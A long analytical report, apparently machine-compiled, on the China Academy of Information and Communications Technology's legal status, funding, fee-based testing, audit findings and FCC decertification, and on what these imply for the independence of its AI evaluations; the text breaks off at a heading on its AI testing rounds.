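# CAICT's legal status, funding and fee-based testing, and the independence of its AI evaluations

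## What CAICT is and what its status as a public institution means

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (中国信息通信研究院, CAICT) is a research institute in Beijing that belongs to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the regulator of industry and telecommunications. It advises the ministry on policy, drafts technical standards, and tests and certifies products. Companies, including AI developers, pay it for testing, certification and consulting. Since April 2024, CAICT has also run the AI Safety Benchmark, a series of safety and security tests of AI models. Whether it can judge those developers' models independently depends first on who owns it, who chooses its leaders, and what it may do with the money it earns.

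CAICT began in 1957 as the research academy of the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications. According to its member profile at the Enterprise Ethereum Alliance, a blockchain industry group, government reorganisations made it the Telecommunications Research Institute of the Ministry of Information Industry in 1998 and of MIIT in 2008. Its English name was long the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research, and people in the industry still used that name in 2018, according to the *Knowledge Base* of DigiChina, Stanford's China technology project.

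By then its work reached well beyond telephone networks. DigiChina described CAICT as a key technical certifier in China's 5G trials, a contributor to the Cybersecurity Law, and one of the outside organisations licensed to take part in the security reviews that the law requires. Its senior staff also wrote articles giving MIIT's view of particular industries. In its 2021 catalogue of products and services, *产品服务导册*, CAICT counted 17 national-level documents and 112 ministry documents for which it had led the drafting support since 2013.

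CAICT's parent ministry, MIIT, is important in AI but is not the main regulator. The analyst Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, identifies the main regulator as the Cyberspace Administration of China, which writes and enforces most of the binding rules. MIIT co-signs those rules, leads on industrial uses of AI, and leaves much of the technical work to subordinate bodies such as CAICT. MIIT therefore has an interest in the growth of the industry whose products CAICT tests, apart from any testing fees.

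### A legal person that the state owns

CAICT calls itself a research public institution directly under MIIT in its catalogue. "Public institution" (事业单位) is a legal category with no close Western equivalent. China's cabinet, the State Council, defines it in the *Provisional Regulations for the Registration and Management of Public Institutions* (1998, revised 2004) as a social service organisation set up for the public good by a state body, or by another organisation using state assets, to work in education, science, culture, health or similar fields. To register, a public institution needs government approval, its own name and premises, suitable staff, a source of funds, and the capacity to bear civil liability independently.

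The definition allows work that looks commercial. The central staffing office's *关于批转《事业单位登记管理暂行条例实施细则》的通知* (2005), which contains the implementing rules, lists inspection and testing, certification, and consulting among the activities of public institutions. An institute that earns its income by testing products is therefore doing one of the things the legal form exists for. The regulations also require institutions to spend lawful earnings on activities within their registered purpose, which implies that they are expected to have income.

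CAICT is a legal person, so unlike a department of MIIT, which acts as part of the ministry, it signs its own contracts and is liable for its own debts. It also differs from a commercial state-owned company, which the government expects to preserve and increase the value of state capital, according to China Development Brief's *New SOE categories*. A public institution has no such task, but it may found for-profit companies if those companies keep separate accounts and register under company law.

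The difference between CAICT and an independent non-profit matters most for judging CAICT's independence. Under the State Council's regulations on associations, *社会团体登记管理条例* (1998), citizens form an association voluntarily to pursue their members' shared aims, and it may not engage in for-profit business. Even an association is not fully independent, since its founders need the consent of a supervising body before they can register it. But CAICT has no members to answer to, and the state founded it and owns the assets it uses. Under the Finance Ministry's rules on public institutions' assets, *事业单位国有资产管理暂行办法* (2006), state property includes whatever an institution builds up from income earned with state assets, and the institution only holds and uses that property. No private owner gets richer when CAICT sells a test, but the academy can still use the proceeds to grow, so it has a reason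 to want customers.

### The reform of 2011 and CAICT's class

China had 1.26 million public institutions with around 30 million employees when Beijing Review (2012) described the plan to reform them. They ranged from village schools to publishing houses, and many had unclear functions. The public complained, among other things, that institutions with administrative powers were imposing needless fines and fees to fund themselves. In response, the government planned to sort the institutions by function. According to China Daily's *Timetable for reform laid out* (2011), it would classify them from 2011 to 2015 and convert the commercial ones into companies before 2020.

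The sorting produced four types of public institution. *关于做好事业单位政府购买服务改革工作的意见* (2016), an opinion from the Finance Ministry and the central staffing office on how government should buy services from public institutions, sets out what each type may do. *China Breaks "Iron Rice Bowl" of Public Service Units* (Chen, 2012) describes how the state meant to fund the two public-service types.

| Type | Typical work | Treatment under the reform |
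|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Exercising government powers | Becomes part of the government, or gives up its powers |
| Public welfare, class one | Compulsory schooling, basic research, public health | Full state funding; may not take government service contracts |
| Public welfare, class two | Universities, non-profit hospitals | Subsidies and government contracts; the market allocates part of its resources |
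| Production and business | Publishing houses, film studios | Becomes a company; competes for government contracts on equal terms |

A class-one institution is funded from the government budget and has little reason to please a paying client. 233网校's *社会服务机构的类型与运作* (2019) gives the bluntest version of the rule, that class-one institutions may not run businesses, while class-two institutions earn income from their work and also receive a subsidy. It is a weak source, a set of study notes that an exam-training company wrote for test candidates. The official texts agree with it on funding but describe a narrower ban, on government service contracts.

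By the end of 2020, under the 2016 opinion, ministries were also to stop giving their class-two institutions grants for any service that outside suppliers could provide, and to buy the service under contract instead. A class-two institution's supervising ministry is therefore also its customer. The ministry could still award the contract directly to its own institution, although the Finance Ministry wanted more competition over time. The Finance Ministry also wanted an institution's performance on one contract to count when the supervising ministry awarded later ones.

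No known official document gives CAICT's class. In its catalogue, the academy states its field and its parent but not its class. It is most likely in class two. CAICT was still a public institution when the catalogue appeared in July 2021, after the deadline for turning commercial institutions into companies, which suggests it was not classed as commercial. It also sells tests and consulting to companies, which fits poorly with class one, whose institutions are meant to be funded entirely by the state. However, the 2016 opinion made separate provision for institutions not yet classified, and CAICT could have been one of them. The word "research" does not settle the question either, because only basic research falls clearly into class one.

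### How MIIT controls its institutions

Whatever its class, CAICT has MIIT as its supervising department, and most of the ministry's power over it follows from that, including its power over personnel. Under the State Council's national personnel regulations, the *事业单位人事管理条例* (2014), the supervising department manages the staff of its institutions on the principle that the Party controls the choice of officials. Institutions must recruit openly for most jobs, except for posts that a higher authority fills by appointment. No public document found for this report names the office that appoints CAICT's president, but one would expect a higher authority to appoint the head of a central institute.

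A report by MIIT's Party group (2021), the committee of senior Party members that runs the ministry, shows how the ministry uses this power. It describes what the group corrected after inspectors from the Party's Central Committee examined MIIT. The group had removed three bureau-level chiefs from their posts after several years of poor appraisals, and was drafting guidance on the leadership teams of the ministry's departments and subordinate units. It had also brought officials into the ministry from MIIT's own institutions, among other places. MIIT therefore appraises managers at such institutes and is also a possible next employer for the ambitious ones.

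The Party group also runs its own inspections. In September 2020 it sent teams to 12 unnamed subordinate units, mainly to check how well they were carrying out Xi Jinping's instructions on industry and information technology. Each unit's follow-up counts in its appraisal. Such inspections can uncover corruption, which helps somewhat to keep a testing body honest. But their main purpose is to keep the institutions in line with the leadership's policy, and nothing in the group's account suggests that the inspectors checked whether test results were correct.

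MIIT controls CAICT's money and property just as closely. A public institution must follow the state's rules on finance and pricing and submit to the finance, tax and audit authorities. Under the Finance Ministry's amended asset rules (2019), it needs MIIT's consent and then, with some exceptions, the Finance Ministry's approval to make outside investments, lease out property or guarantee a loan. Selling a building or land requires the same two steps. The purchasing opinion of 2016 gives ministries further control over funding, because when a ministry begins to buy a service from its own institution, the budget for that service moves from the institution to the ministry.

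Test fees may pay for much of CAICT's daily work, but it relies on the central government for large investments. In October 2025, CAICT invited bids to build a new campus in Beijing's Tongzhou district, with about 286,000 square metres of floor space and an estimated contract value of 2.45 billion yuan. Central government investment was to cover the full cost.

An institute's subsidiaries are the hardest part of it to control, because they can earn money outside its own accounts. The Center for Information Industry Development (赛迪研究院), a sister institution under MIIT, controls 20 companies, according to its recruitment notice *中国电子信息产业发展研究院2025年博士后研究人员招聘公告* (2025). CAICT has companies too. A profile on the job site Zhaopin describes one in Baoding that CAICT set up to commercialise its research, with planned centres for testing 5G equipment, connected vehicles and industrial networks.

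MIIT has regulated such holdings since at least 2011. Its *关于印发《工业和信息化部所属事业单位国有资产对外投资管理暂行办法》的通知* (2011) limited the ministry's institutions to investing in ventures closely tied to their main work, barred them from trading in shares, futures and derivatives, and required the returns to enter the institution's budget. The Party group's 2021 report mentions a reform plan for companies belonging to these institutions, under which the institutions were to strictly limit new companies and shut down "zombie" firms and poor performers. The report does not list the companies or give their revenue. The rules on returns bring a subsidiary's dividends into its parent's budget but do not reveal the subsidiary's customers to outsiders.

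### Three kinds of income, and one filed report

A public institution's accounts distinguish three main kinds of income. Fiscal appropriation (财政拨款) is money from the state budget, professional-activity income (事业收入) comes from the institution's core professional work and related services, and operating income (经营收入) comes from business outside that core. Testing is part of CAICT's core work, so a fee from an AI developer would normally count as professional-activity income. CAICT could therefore report little operating income and still depend heavily on companies. A small appropriation would not prove that CAICT is financially independent of the state either, because a ministry can replace a grant with a service contract.

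By 31 March each year, every public institution must report on the previous year to its registrar and to the authority that approved its founding. CAICT and Shenzhen's bureau of industry and information technology co-sponsor one such institution, the Shenzhen-based China branch of the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, which supports cooperation in telecommunications among Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The branch completed its annual report for 2022, *事业单位法人年度报告书* (2023), on 30 March 2023, and its sponsors cleared it for publication the same day.

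The institute is registered as self-funded (经费自理). Under the Shenzhen Finance Bureau's budget rules for such bodies, *深圳市级财政核拨补助、经费自理、企业化运作事业单位预算管理办法*, a self-funded institution uses "certain policy resources" to earn income and pays its ordinary costs from it. The city gives it no regular operating money but may buy its services, and its main business must not be run for profit. The institute's work that year fits this description. It supported meetings of BRICS communications ministers, helped the city draft policy on digital infrastructure, and assessed 65 Shenzhen industrial firms for their readiness for smart manufacturing, as part of its work on a city programme that subsidises technical upgrades. The institute did not state who paid for the assessments.

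The accounts don't fill the gap either. The institute began with 30 million yuan of start-up capital. Its net assets rose by two-thirds during 2022, from 135.4 million yuan to 226.6 million, although its main business may not be run for profit. The published form doesn't break down income, so readers can't tell how much of the 91 million yuan increase came from the city, CAICT or companies.

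## What budgets and service catalogues show about CAICT's income

CAICT has no known published budget, final accounts or annual report of its own. That leaves no public figure for its total income, for the split between fiscal appropriation, professional-activity income and operating income, or for its earnings from testing. The BRICS institute in Shenzhen leaves income out of its annual filing as a public institution, and CAICT's filing would too if it followed the same form.

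MIIT's public budget combines CAICT with the ministry's other institutes and the seven defence-linked universities it oversees, so a total for professional-activity income would mix test fees with tuition and university research contracts. The budget's list of the ministry's duties is more useful. In the 2022 budget, translated into English by CSET (2022), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, these duties include writing technical specifications for industry, managing access to the telecommunications sector, organising security assessments of new technologies and promoting the software industry. Several of them create demand for tests, which CAICT sells.

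### A sister institute's budget

The China Industrial Internet Research Institute (中国工业互联网研究院), one of CAICT's sister institutes, does publish its figures. The table below comes from its budget, *2026年度部门预算* (2026). The central staffing office approved the institute in 2018 as a public institution directly under MIIT, to work on connecting factories and machines to the internet.

| Source of funds, 2026 | Million yuan | Share of total | Share of new income |
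|---|---|---|---|
| Professional-activity income | 545.0 | 67.7% | 90.1% |
| Fiscal appropriation | 35.8 | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| Other income, such as interest | 23.0 | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| Payments from subordinate units | 1.0 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Carried over from earlier years | 129.5 | 16.1% | – |
| Drawn from non-appropriated surplus | 70.9 | 8.8% | – |
| Total | 805.2 | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows the 604.8 million yuan the institute expects to bring in during 2026, excluding money from earlier years. Nine-tenths of that is professional-activity income. The institute plans to spend 23.5% less from its appropriation than in 2025. The 2026 appropriation covers 19.8 million yuan, or 5.5%, of the 359 million yuan planned for salaries and running costs. Although the institute belongs entirely to MIIT, it has to find the rest elsewhere.

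The budget gives professional-activity income, the 90%, as a single number without listing the payers or the services, so it doesn't show how much came from companies. The institute builds and manages a national data centre for industry, which is work for the state, and it also offers technical consulting, product development, training and exhibitions. MIIT could be the institute's largest customer or a minor one. The budget also has no line for operating income, although some of these services look commercial. If CAICT published a budget in the same format, it would show how much CAICT depends on appropriations but not how much it depends on AI developers.

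These shares cannot be applied to CAICT. The other institute is less than a decade old, and its listed duties are mostly research and running national data systems, with a test platform as one item among many. CAICT is decades older and sells tests that manufacturers need before they can put a product on the market. Its appropriation may also vary more from year to year, depending on how its accounts record the central government's money for the new campus in Tongzhou. Although both institutes are under the same ministry, they may have very different customers, and no public information shows how similar the two are.

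### What CAICT does for the state and what it sells

CAICT's July 2021 sales catalogue gives no revenue figures either, but it lists services in 38 fields, from 5G to emergency management. In each field, CAICT offers one or more of four kinds of service: technical trials, testing and certification, consulting, and "public platforms", which are mostly monitoring and data systems. It markets them to companies and to governments at every level, so a consulting fee may come from a city that wants an industrial plan.

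The catalogue lists policy work first. CAICT led the drafting support for 17 national-level documents. Nine were State Council documents, and the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the other eight. Ministries issued the remaining 112 documents, 49 jointly and 63 on their own. CAICT also names the State Council's AI development plan and MIIT's three-year AI plan among the policies it supported. It doesn't state whether MIIT pays for such work through a grant or a contract, or expects it as part of the academy's ordinary duties.

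Some of CAICT's work for the state goes beyond advice. New America's *Profile* (2018) described CAICT as a think tank with significant regulatory roles, and the catalogue supports this description. The platforms it lists include MIIT's command system for cybersecurity emergencies, a system for checking the registration of telephone users, and a national system for managing information security on the internet. Companies that buy tests from CAICT may also be supervised with the help of these systems.

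CAICT's service catalogue has a short entry on AI. Under testing and certification, it lists "trustworthy AI" assessments and evaluations that grade AI systems by level. Under consulting, it lists standard-setting, technical research, policy research and industrial planning. A separate entry on digital security lists safety and security tests of AI.

CAICT presents this combination of policy research, standard-setting and testing as its main selling point. It calls itself the only body in China to link every step from research and standards through testing to industry promotion. Customers benefit because the people who drafted a standard know best what it requires. But anyone relying on the test results has reason to be cautious, because a testing body that writes standards can create a market for its own tests, and one that promotes an industry has reason to want that industry's products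 to do well.

In one case outside AI, CAICT has been operator, adviser and tester at once. China has a national system of identifiers for industrial goods and machines, which works somewhat like the internet's domain name system. CAICT builds and runs the top-level nodes, and secondary nodes for particular industries connect to them. In *新基建产品手册* (2020), its manual of "new infrastructure" products, CAICT reported that it had advised on building secondary nodes in nearly 20 industries and had tested whether 47 secondary nodes were fit to connect to the top level, checking their functions, performance, security and data. The manual doesn't give the failure rate or the fees.

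In the AI part of the manual, CAICT offers to help provinces and AI companies draft standards and specifications, following version 2.0 of the evaluation system of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body that CAICT helped set up. CAICT also offers to test AI products. A company could in principle help shape a standard as CAICT's client and later return as a client for the test, though no AI company is known to have done both under this offer.

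CAICT combined the two kinds of work in a project with the equipment maker Huawei. It supported Huawei's participation in several standards projects for time-sensitive networking, a technique for delivering data at guaranteed times, and built a test bed with the company. Tests there covered chips and devices from several manufacturers, and CAICT described the project as support for Huawei's product development. Such partnerships are common in telecommunications, where standards need industrial partners, but here CAICT built the test facility with a company that had products to test.

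### Tests that the law requires and tests that companies choose

The law creates one of the two sources of demand for CAICT's testing. Telecommunications equipment such as a mobile phone needs a network-access licence from MIIT before it can connect to China's public networks, and products on a state list need China Compulsory Certification (CCC) before they can be sold. CAICT offers the tests for both, as well as CCC certification itself. It also offers the inspections that makers of "intelligent" medical devices need for registration, and reviews of companies seeking to enter the data-centre business.

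A manufacturer cannot avoid a mandatory test, although it may be able to choose another authorised laboratory. A laboratory's income from such tests depends mainly on how many products come to market and whether the state continues to authorise the laboratory. This gives CAICT some protection from customer pressure, since a company that fails must still pass the test at an authorised laboratory. It also ties CAICT more closely to the regulators who decide which tests are compulsory and who may carry them out.

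The other reason companies seek CAICT's assessments is reputation. This applies to the trustworthy AI assessments, the assessments of cloud services and the tests of data products. A supplier that passes one of the data tests receives a report and a certificate, which CAICT's manual describes as proof of the product's capability and a basis for buyers' choices. By April 2020, CAICT had carried out more than 100 AI evaluations for companies, including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

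Voluntary testing, which relies on reputation, is a less dependable source of business than testing required by law. CAICT assessed blockchain products for 42 organisations in 2018 and 20 in 2019. The manual does not explain the fall, and two years in one field are weak evidence about the whole business, but the fall is consistent with customers being free to stay away. A company that expects a poor public result has little reason to pay for a voluntary test, and a testing body that wants repeat business has a reason to keep its customers happy.

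But CAICT also has a commercial reason to keep its tests credible, especially if it expects to sell them for many years. If every applicant received a certificate, buyers would soon learn nothing from it, and companies would stop paying for it. This incentive is weaker if buyers can't see who failed, because they may then take a long time to notice that a test has become too easy.

Who pays for a test also matters, because a buyer generally wants to hear about defects. Between 2017 and 2019, CAICT completed six projects for the operator China Mobile on a new type of 5G transport equipment, and by April 2020 it was working on four more. Some of these projects were tests that China Mobile commissioned for its bulk purchases of equipment made by other companies. CAICT also tests phones for foreign operators, with authorisations from Orange and Vodafone, and reported more than 100 such projects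 a year. The operators set the requirements for these tests, but the phone makers have the stronger interest in passing. CAICT described the market for testing against international rules and industry standards as fiercely competitive, which suggests that it has to compete for at least some of its laboratory customers.

Some clients want CAICT to help improve their product as well as test it. For the carmaker Changan, CAICT built an automated test system for the cloud platform that serves its connected cars, ran stress tests, and then helped improve the platform's performance until it could handle two million vehicles online. Changan named CAICT one of its best suppliers. This is useful engineering work, and nobody was relying on CAICT as a neutral judge. There would be a conflict of interest if the same team later publicly rated the platform, because it would be assessing its own improvements.

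No official or published price is known for CAICT's network-access tests, CCC tests or trustworthy AI assessments, and the 2021 catalogue lists none. The number of AI evaluations therefore cannot be used to calculate revenue, and there is no way to tell whether AI developers are an important source of income for CAICT or a small one compared with makers of phones and network equipment. Even a low price would not show that AI developers bring in little income, since a cheap assessment can lead to a consulting contract.

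### Laboratories, companies and the AI alliance

CAICT sells much of its testing under the name China Telecommunication Technology Labs (CTTL). The Car Connectivity Consortium, an industry group for linking phones and cars, describes CTTL as the brand of CAICT's testing and certification business in its profile *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)*. A buyer who sees both names on a report is therefore getting one organization's opinion. In January 2024, CAICT announced on its website for companies seeking access to foreign markets that the labs had issued their first evaluation certificate for a smart-highway system. The same page reports that CTTL Terminal Labs helped chips pass an outside security certification, so the brand covers helping applicants as well as evaluating them.

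A brand is not necessarily a separate company, and there is no known public list of CAICT's testing and certification subsidiaries and their revenue. One identifiable subsidiary is the company in Baoding. Besides the company's planned test centres, its Zhaopin profile lists advice to government, technical platforms to support regulators and a base for making instruments. At least one of CAICT's companies therefore also combines state and commercial work.

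AIIA, by contrast, is a membership alliance. A group of institutions founded it in October 2017 under the leadership of four government bodies, including MIIT and the Cyberspace Administration of China. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021) examines the membership list from March 2020. The alliance reported 630 members and named 567, of which 511 were companies. Members fall into three tiers, which are, from the top, vice-chairs, board members and ordinary members. Ten working groups cover subjects such as standards, policy and intellectual property.

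Companies dominate AIIA by headcount, and it is officially market-driven, but the state's share rises with rank. Government bodies and state-owned enterprises made up 9% of ordinary members, 19% of board members and nearly half of the vice-chairs. China Mobile, which commissioned the 5G tests from CAICT, was one of the vice-chairs. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, which had all bought AI evaluations from CAICT by 2020, were also members. Luong and Arnold infer from the alliance's leadership that its activities probably follow the central government's priorities where these differ from the industry's. They don't trace how the alliance reached particular decisions.

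AIIA membership can bring money as well as contacts. The alliance runs national competitions whose finalists typically receive investment, tax benefits and research subsidies. iDeepWise won its medical AI competition in 2018 and received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and 20 million yuan of investment from a state-backed fund. A young company may therefore gain far more from the alliance's goodwill than it pays for a test.

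The alliance has also argued that authoritative third-party platforms such as itself, rather than private companies, should lead the standardisation of AI chips. CAICT could gain from this because it uses the alliance's standards as the base of its own testing, with industry and international standards above them. If more companies accept the alliance's standards, the potential market for CAICT's assessments grows.

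AIIA's finances are as opaque as CAICT's. Luong and Arnold report that the alliance receives government funding, but no schedule of membership dues is publicly known. It is unclear whether vice-chairs pay more than ordinary members, whether members get a discount on evaluations, or whether any of the alliance's money goes to CAICT.

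## What audits and impartiality rules show about conflicts of interest

CAICT drafts standards, advises companies and tests their products, which gives it conflicts of interest whether or not it acts on them. Chinese law on certification and ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for test laboratories, both aim to keep such conflicts from affecting results. They cover different parts of CAICT's work, and it is unclear how far either applies to its AI evaluations.

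### What the impartiality rules cover

The main Chinese rules are in the State Council's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Certification and Accreditation* (2023), which date from 2003 and were revised for the third time in July 2023. Under Article 13, a certification body may not have "ties of interest" (利益关系) with administrative organs. It may not accept funding, or develop or market products, if doing so could affect its objectivity. It also may not have ties to a client through assets or management.

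The ban on ties of interest with administrative organs poses a problem for CAICT, because MIIT, an administrative organ, controls the academy. The State Council's regulations do not define "ties of interest", so the ban could stop any institute belonging to a ministry from certifying anything, or it could cover only arrangements such as sharing fees with officials. CAICT openly offers China Compulsory Certification, which only bodies designated by the certification regulator may carry out, so the regulator seems to read the ban narrowly in practice. It may also regard a separate company under CAICT as sufficiently separate from the ministry.

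The ban on ties to administrative organs carries weaker penalties than the other bans. Article 58 lets the regulator suspend or close a certification body that has ties to its clients, or that takes funding or does development work that could compromise its impartiality, but it sets no penalty for ties to an administrative organ.

Laboratories that only test products face lighter rules. A laboratory needs official approval if its results are to serve as proof for the public. An official commentary on the approval criteria traces this requirement to several laws, including the Metrology Law, which requires provincial or higher authorities to check a product-testing body's ability and reliability. When a laboratory's tests support a certification, it must also follow the full procedure, report truthfully and keep records. But Article 13 doesn't mention laboratories. In 2021 the market regulator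 published a draft revision that would have brought testing within the regulations' general scope, and it consulted again on a new draft in July 2023. The revision the State Council issued that month kept the old scope.

CAICT's compulsory certification work therefore falls under Article 13, while its network-access tests fall under the laboratory rules. Its "trustworthy AI" assessments are harder to classify, because CAICT's catalogue lists them under the heading of testing and certification. If CAICT formally certifies that an AI system meets a standard, Article 13 should apply, and Article 20 would require CAICT to publish its fees. If CAICT only reports test results, neither article applies. The lack of a known price list is consistent with CAICT only reporting test results, but doesn't prove it.

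The 2017 edition of the ISO/IEC 17025 standard requires a laboratory to work impartially and not to let commercial, financial or other pressures compromise its work. The laboratory must keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including those from its ownership, management, finances and contracts, and be able to show how it removes or reduces them. The standard therefore allows state ownership and client fees, provided the laboratory manages the risks they create. It does not cover consulting and policy work, but a laboratory whose parent does both has to treat them as possible risks.

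CAICT's laboratory brand, CTTL, has held accreditation under this standard. In an October 2025 order, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) quoted test reports in which CTTL described itself as accredited to the 2005 edition by the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation. Accreditation applies only to a listed set of tests, so accreditation for radio equipment is not evidence of how CAICT tests AI models.

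### What state auditors found at CAICT

The clearest evidence that CAICT has misused its position comes from China's National Audit Office (审计署), which examined 41 central departments and 188 of their subordinate units between November 2022 and February 2023. Its results, *中央部门单位2022年度预算执行等情况审计结果*, include five findings about CAICT. A later list, *中央部门单位2022年度预算执行等审计查出问题的整改情况*, includes the corrections that CAICT reported.

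| Finding | Period | Amount | Reported correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper charges to telecom businesses, made by relying on administrative resources | 2020 to August 2022 | 8.4 million yuan | CAICT stopped charging |
| Contracts with seven companies to obtain telecom licences for them | 2020 to August 2022 | 5.44 million yuan in contract value | CAICT ended unfinished contracts and gave up the service |
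| Supplying outsiders with data that CAICT had obtained free through administrative approvals | 2021 and 2022 | 1.2 million yuan | CAICT stopped supplying the data |
| Liquidation proceeds that three subsidiaries had not paid to the state | Up to August 2022 | 12.18 million yuan | The companies declared the money, for payment in 2024 |
| Offices lent free to a subsidiary without approval | December 2018 | 542 square metres, originally worth 7 million yuan | CAICT took the offices back |

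The licence contracts matter most for CAICT's independence. MIIT decided whether to grant the licences, and CAICT, its own institute, sold companies help in getting them. A company could reasonably have thought that hiring CAICT would improve its chances, or that refusing would harm them. The auditors did not report that any client received a licence it should not have had, but the arrangement let CAICT profit from its closeness to the regulator. The same concern arises when CAICT sells tests to companies that MIIT regulates.

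The data sales had a similar basis. Companies seeking an approval have to give the authorities information, and CAICT sold data it had received this way. A commercial competitor without a role in the approvals could not have offered the same product.

The findings about subsidiaries concern the state's money more than CAICT's impartiality, but they do show that MIIT's rules on its institutes' companies didn't work reliably. Three companies had kept proceeds that belonged to the treasury, and the free use of state-owned offices subsidised a CAICT company.

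The corrections CAICT reported were all changes to its future conduct, including closer checks on contracts related to administrative licences. It reported no refunds to the companies that had paid and no discipline for the staff involved, though it may have taken such steps without reporting them. Other organisations in the same list did report similar steps. For example, a think tank under the National Development and Reform Commission returned an unapproved donation of 200,000 yuan, and a unit of the Foreign Ministry removed two people from their posts.

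None of these findings concerns AI tests. The auditors described the payers as "telecom business operators", which can include internet companies as well as phone networks, because many online services also need a telecom licence. They did not name the companies, so there is no way to tell whether any were AI developers.

The auditors also did not report that CAICT had falsified a test or sold a favourable result. This is weak evidence in CAICT's favour, because state auditors do sometimes report bad certification results. 审计署's *中央部门单位2024年度预算执行等情况审计结果* describes how a certification centre under China's central bank, together with two of the bank's provincial branches, forced 5,655 commercial bank outlets to take part in a paid service certification. Some outlets passed despite falling short of the standard. But budget audits mainly follow money and property, and financial auditors would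 find a biased AI score much harder to spot than an improper fee.

### How CAICT compares with other institutes

The National Audit Office (审计署) found conduct similar to CAICT's at other MIIT bodies in the same audit of 2022 budgets. The China Electronics Standardization Institute and a company under MIIT's Equipment Industry Development Center had used administrative influence to collect 6.75 million yuan in membership and service fees. The center had also turned data it received free through its official role into reports, which it sold to 29 vehicle makers for a gain of 150,000 yuan.

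Across the central government, 29 subordinate units made 558 million yuan in improper profits or charges, through means such as subcontracting work and lending out their qualification certificates. CAICT's charges, licence contracts and data sales add up to about 15 million yuan, less than 3% of that sum. One forestry survey institute signed 15.8 million yuan of improper contracts for services connected with official approvals, and collected another 51.5 million yuan by lending its qualifications to companies.

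The wider pattern suggests that the incentive comes from the system rather than from CAICT in particular, but this does not make CAICT's test results more trustworthy. A ministry's institutes have official connections that companies value, and many have to earn part of their own budgets.

MIIT had already tried to stop this kind of charging. Auditors of the 2020 budgets found that a company under MIIT's talent exchange centre had improperly charged training providers 13.6 million yuan while running courses for the ministry. According to *中央部门单位2020年度预算执行等审计查出问题的整改情况*, MIIT responded in 2021 by ordering all its units to check themselves and banning them from using administrative resources or influence to set up fees. The MIIT entry does not name CAICT, but CAICT's improper charges ran from 2020 to August 2022. The order therefore did not end them, and outside auditors had to find them.

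The MIIT entry in the following year's list, *中央部门单位2021年度预算执行等审计查出问题的整改情况*, does not mention CAICT either. Most of the problems in it concern property, procurement and budgeting at other institutes. Three companies under other MIIT institutes had underpaid the state by about 9 million yuan, which resembles the later finding about CAICT's subsidiaries.

The 2023 entry again does not name CAICT, but it shows that institutes continued to charge companies improperly. According to *中央部门单位2023年度预算执行等审计查出问题的整改情况*, the China Industrial Internet Research Institute, CAICT's sister institute, improperly charged five companies 3.76 million yuan in 2021 and 2022. Two unnamed MIIT units earned 24.5 million yuan between 2020 and 2023 by charging for government data. The entry does not show whether CAICT was one of them.

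The audit office concentrates on selected units each year and lists the problems it finds, so a unit may be missing from the list because the auditors found nothing or because they did not look closely.

The 2023 list also includes a case that auditors called a false correction. Inspectors had earlier told the Center for Information Industry Development, another of CAICT's sister institutes, to stop running unapproved awards for which it charged companies. The centre changed its role from organiser to "adviser", while two of its subsidiaries continued the forum and the awards and collected 1.69 million yuan in sponsorship. There is no sign that CAICT did the same, but the only public record of its corrections is an official summary, without the contracts or accounts outsiders would need to check them.

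A case outside MIIT more closely resembles the conflict in CAICT's testing business. The Nuclear and Radiation Safety Center, which belongs to the environment ministry, carried out technical reviews for three kinds of official approval. Between 2020 and 2023 it also sold related technical services, for 5.66 million yuan, to four companies applying for approval. After the auditors objected, the centre listed the services it could no longer take on, to keep its reviews separate from its paid advice.

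State auditors can therefore fault an organisation for both assessing and consulting, even without evidence that a review was wrong. They raised no such objection to CAICT's tests in the 2022 audit. But the nuclear centre's reviews were part of an official approval process, while companies choose to buy CAICT's trustworthy AI assessments. The objection may not apply to a voluntary assessment, even if the same organisation advises the developer and scores its product.

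### The American ruling on CAICT's laboratories

Outside China, the strongest official judgement on CAICT's independence comes from the FCC, which approves radio equipment for the American market. Manufacturers must use laboratories the FCC recognises. CTTL had been one of them since 2007, and its tests had contributed to thousands of approvals, including some for the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE.

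In May 2025 the FCC adopted rules against recognising laboratories that a "prohibited entity" owns, controls or directs. Prohibited entities include governments that the US Commerce Department has named as foreign adversaries, such as China's. A stake of at least 10% counts as ownership or control, as does the power to decide important matters, even if unused, or a place in a government hierarchy.

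The FCC (2025) notified CTTL on 8 September that it intended to begin proceedings. It traced control of the laboratory through CAICT and MIIT to the State Council. CTTL replied twice and did not dispute state ownership either time. In its first reply, it described a wholly state-owned institution that CAICT had set up with two local authorities in Chongqing, which appears to describe a sister laboratory there. In its second, it stated that its legal entity was CAICT, a public institution wholly owned by the People's Republic of China.

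The case ended with the FCC's *Order Withdrawing Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026), which took effect on 12 February. The FCC does not accept tests that CTTL performs after that date. The Chongqing Academy of Information and Communications lost its recognition in the same month (Urbach, 2026). CAICT had also held a separate recognition under its own name but did not apply to renew it, according to Cooley's *FCC Acts in Campaign Against 'Bad' Equipment Test Labs* (2025).

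CTTL objected that the decision was political and that the FCC had no evidence of poor quality or technical incompetence. It added that its testing had never led to a breach of client trust or an information security incident. The FCC did not find that any CTTL result was false. It replied that it had settled the policy question when it adopted the rules, and that CTTL had conceded the facts about ownership.

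CTTL's objection has some merit. The FCC's rule is a security measure aimed at particular governments, not a general test of impartiality, so a laboratory owned by a ministry in a friendly country could keep its recognition. Still, the ownership finding doesn't depend on American suspicion of China, because CTTL confirmed it in its own filing.

The FCC handled a case of actual falsification differently. Later in 2026, the agency reported that 33 equipment approvals had apparently relied on identical test reports from another laboratory, SLG-CPC, often for entirely different products. SLG-CPC admitted submitting falsified reports.

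## What the record of CAICT's AI evaluations shows about its incentives

State auditors have criticised CAICT's telecom fees but have reported nothing about its AI tests. Evidence about the AI tests comes from CAICT's announcements and research reports, companies that passed, and a few outside researchers.

### One round, from registration to certificate

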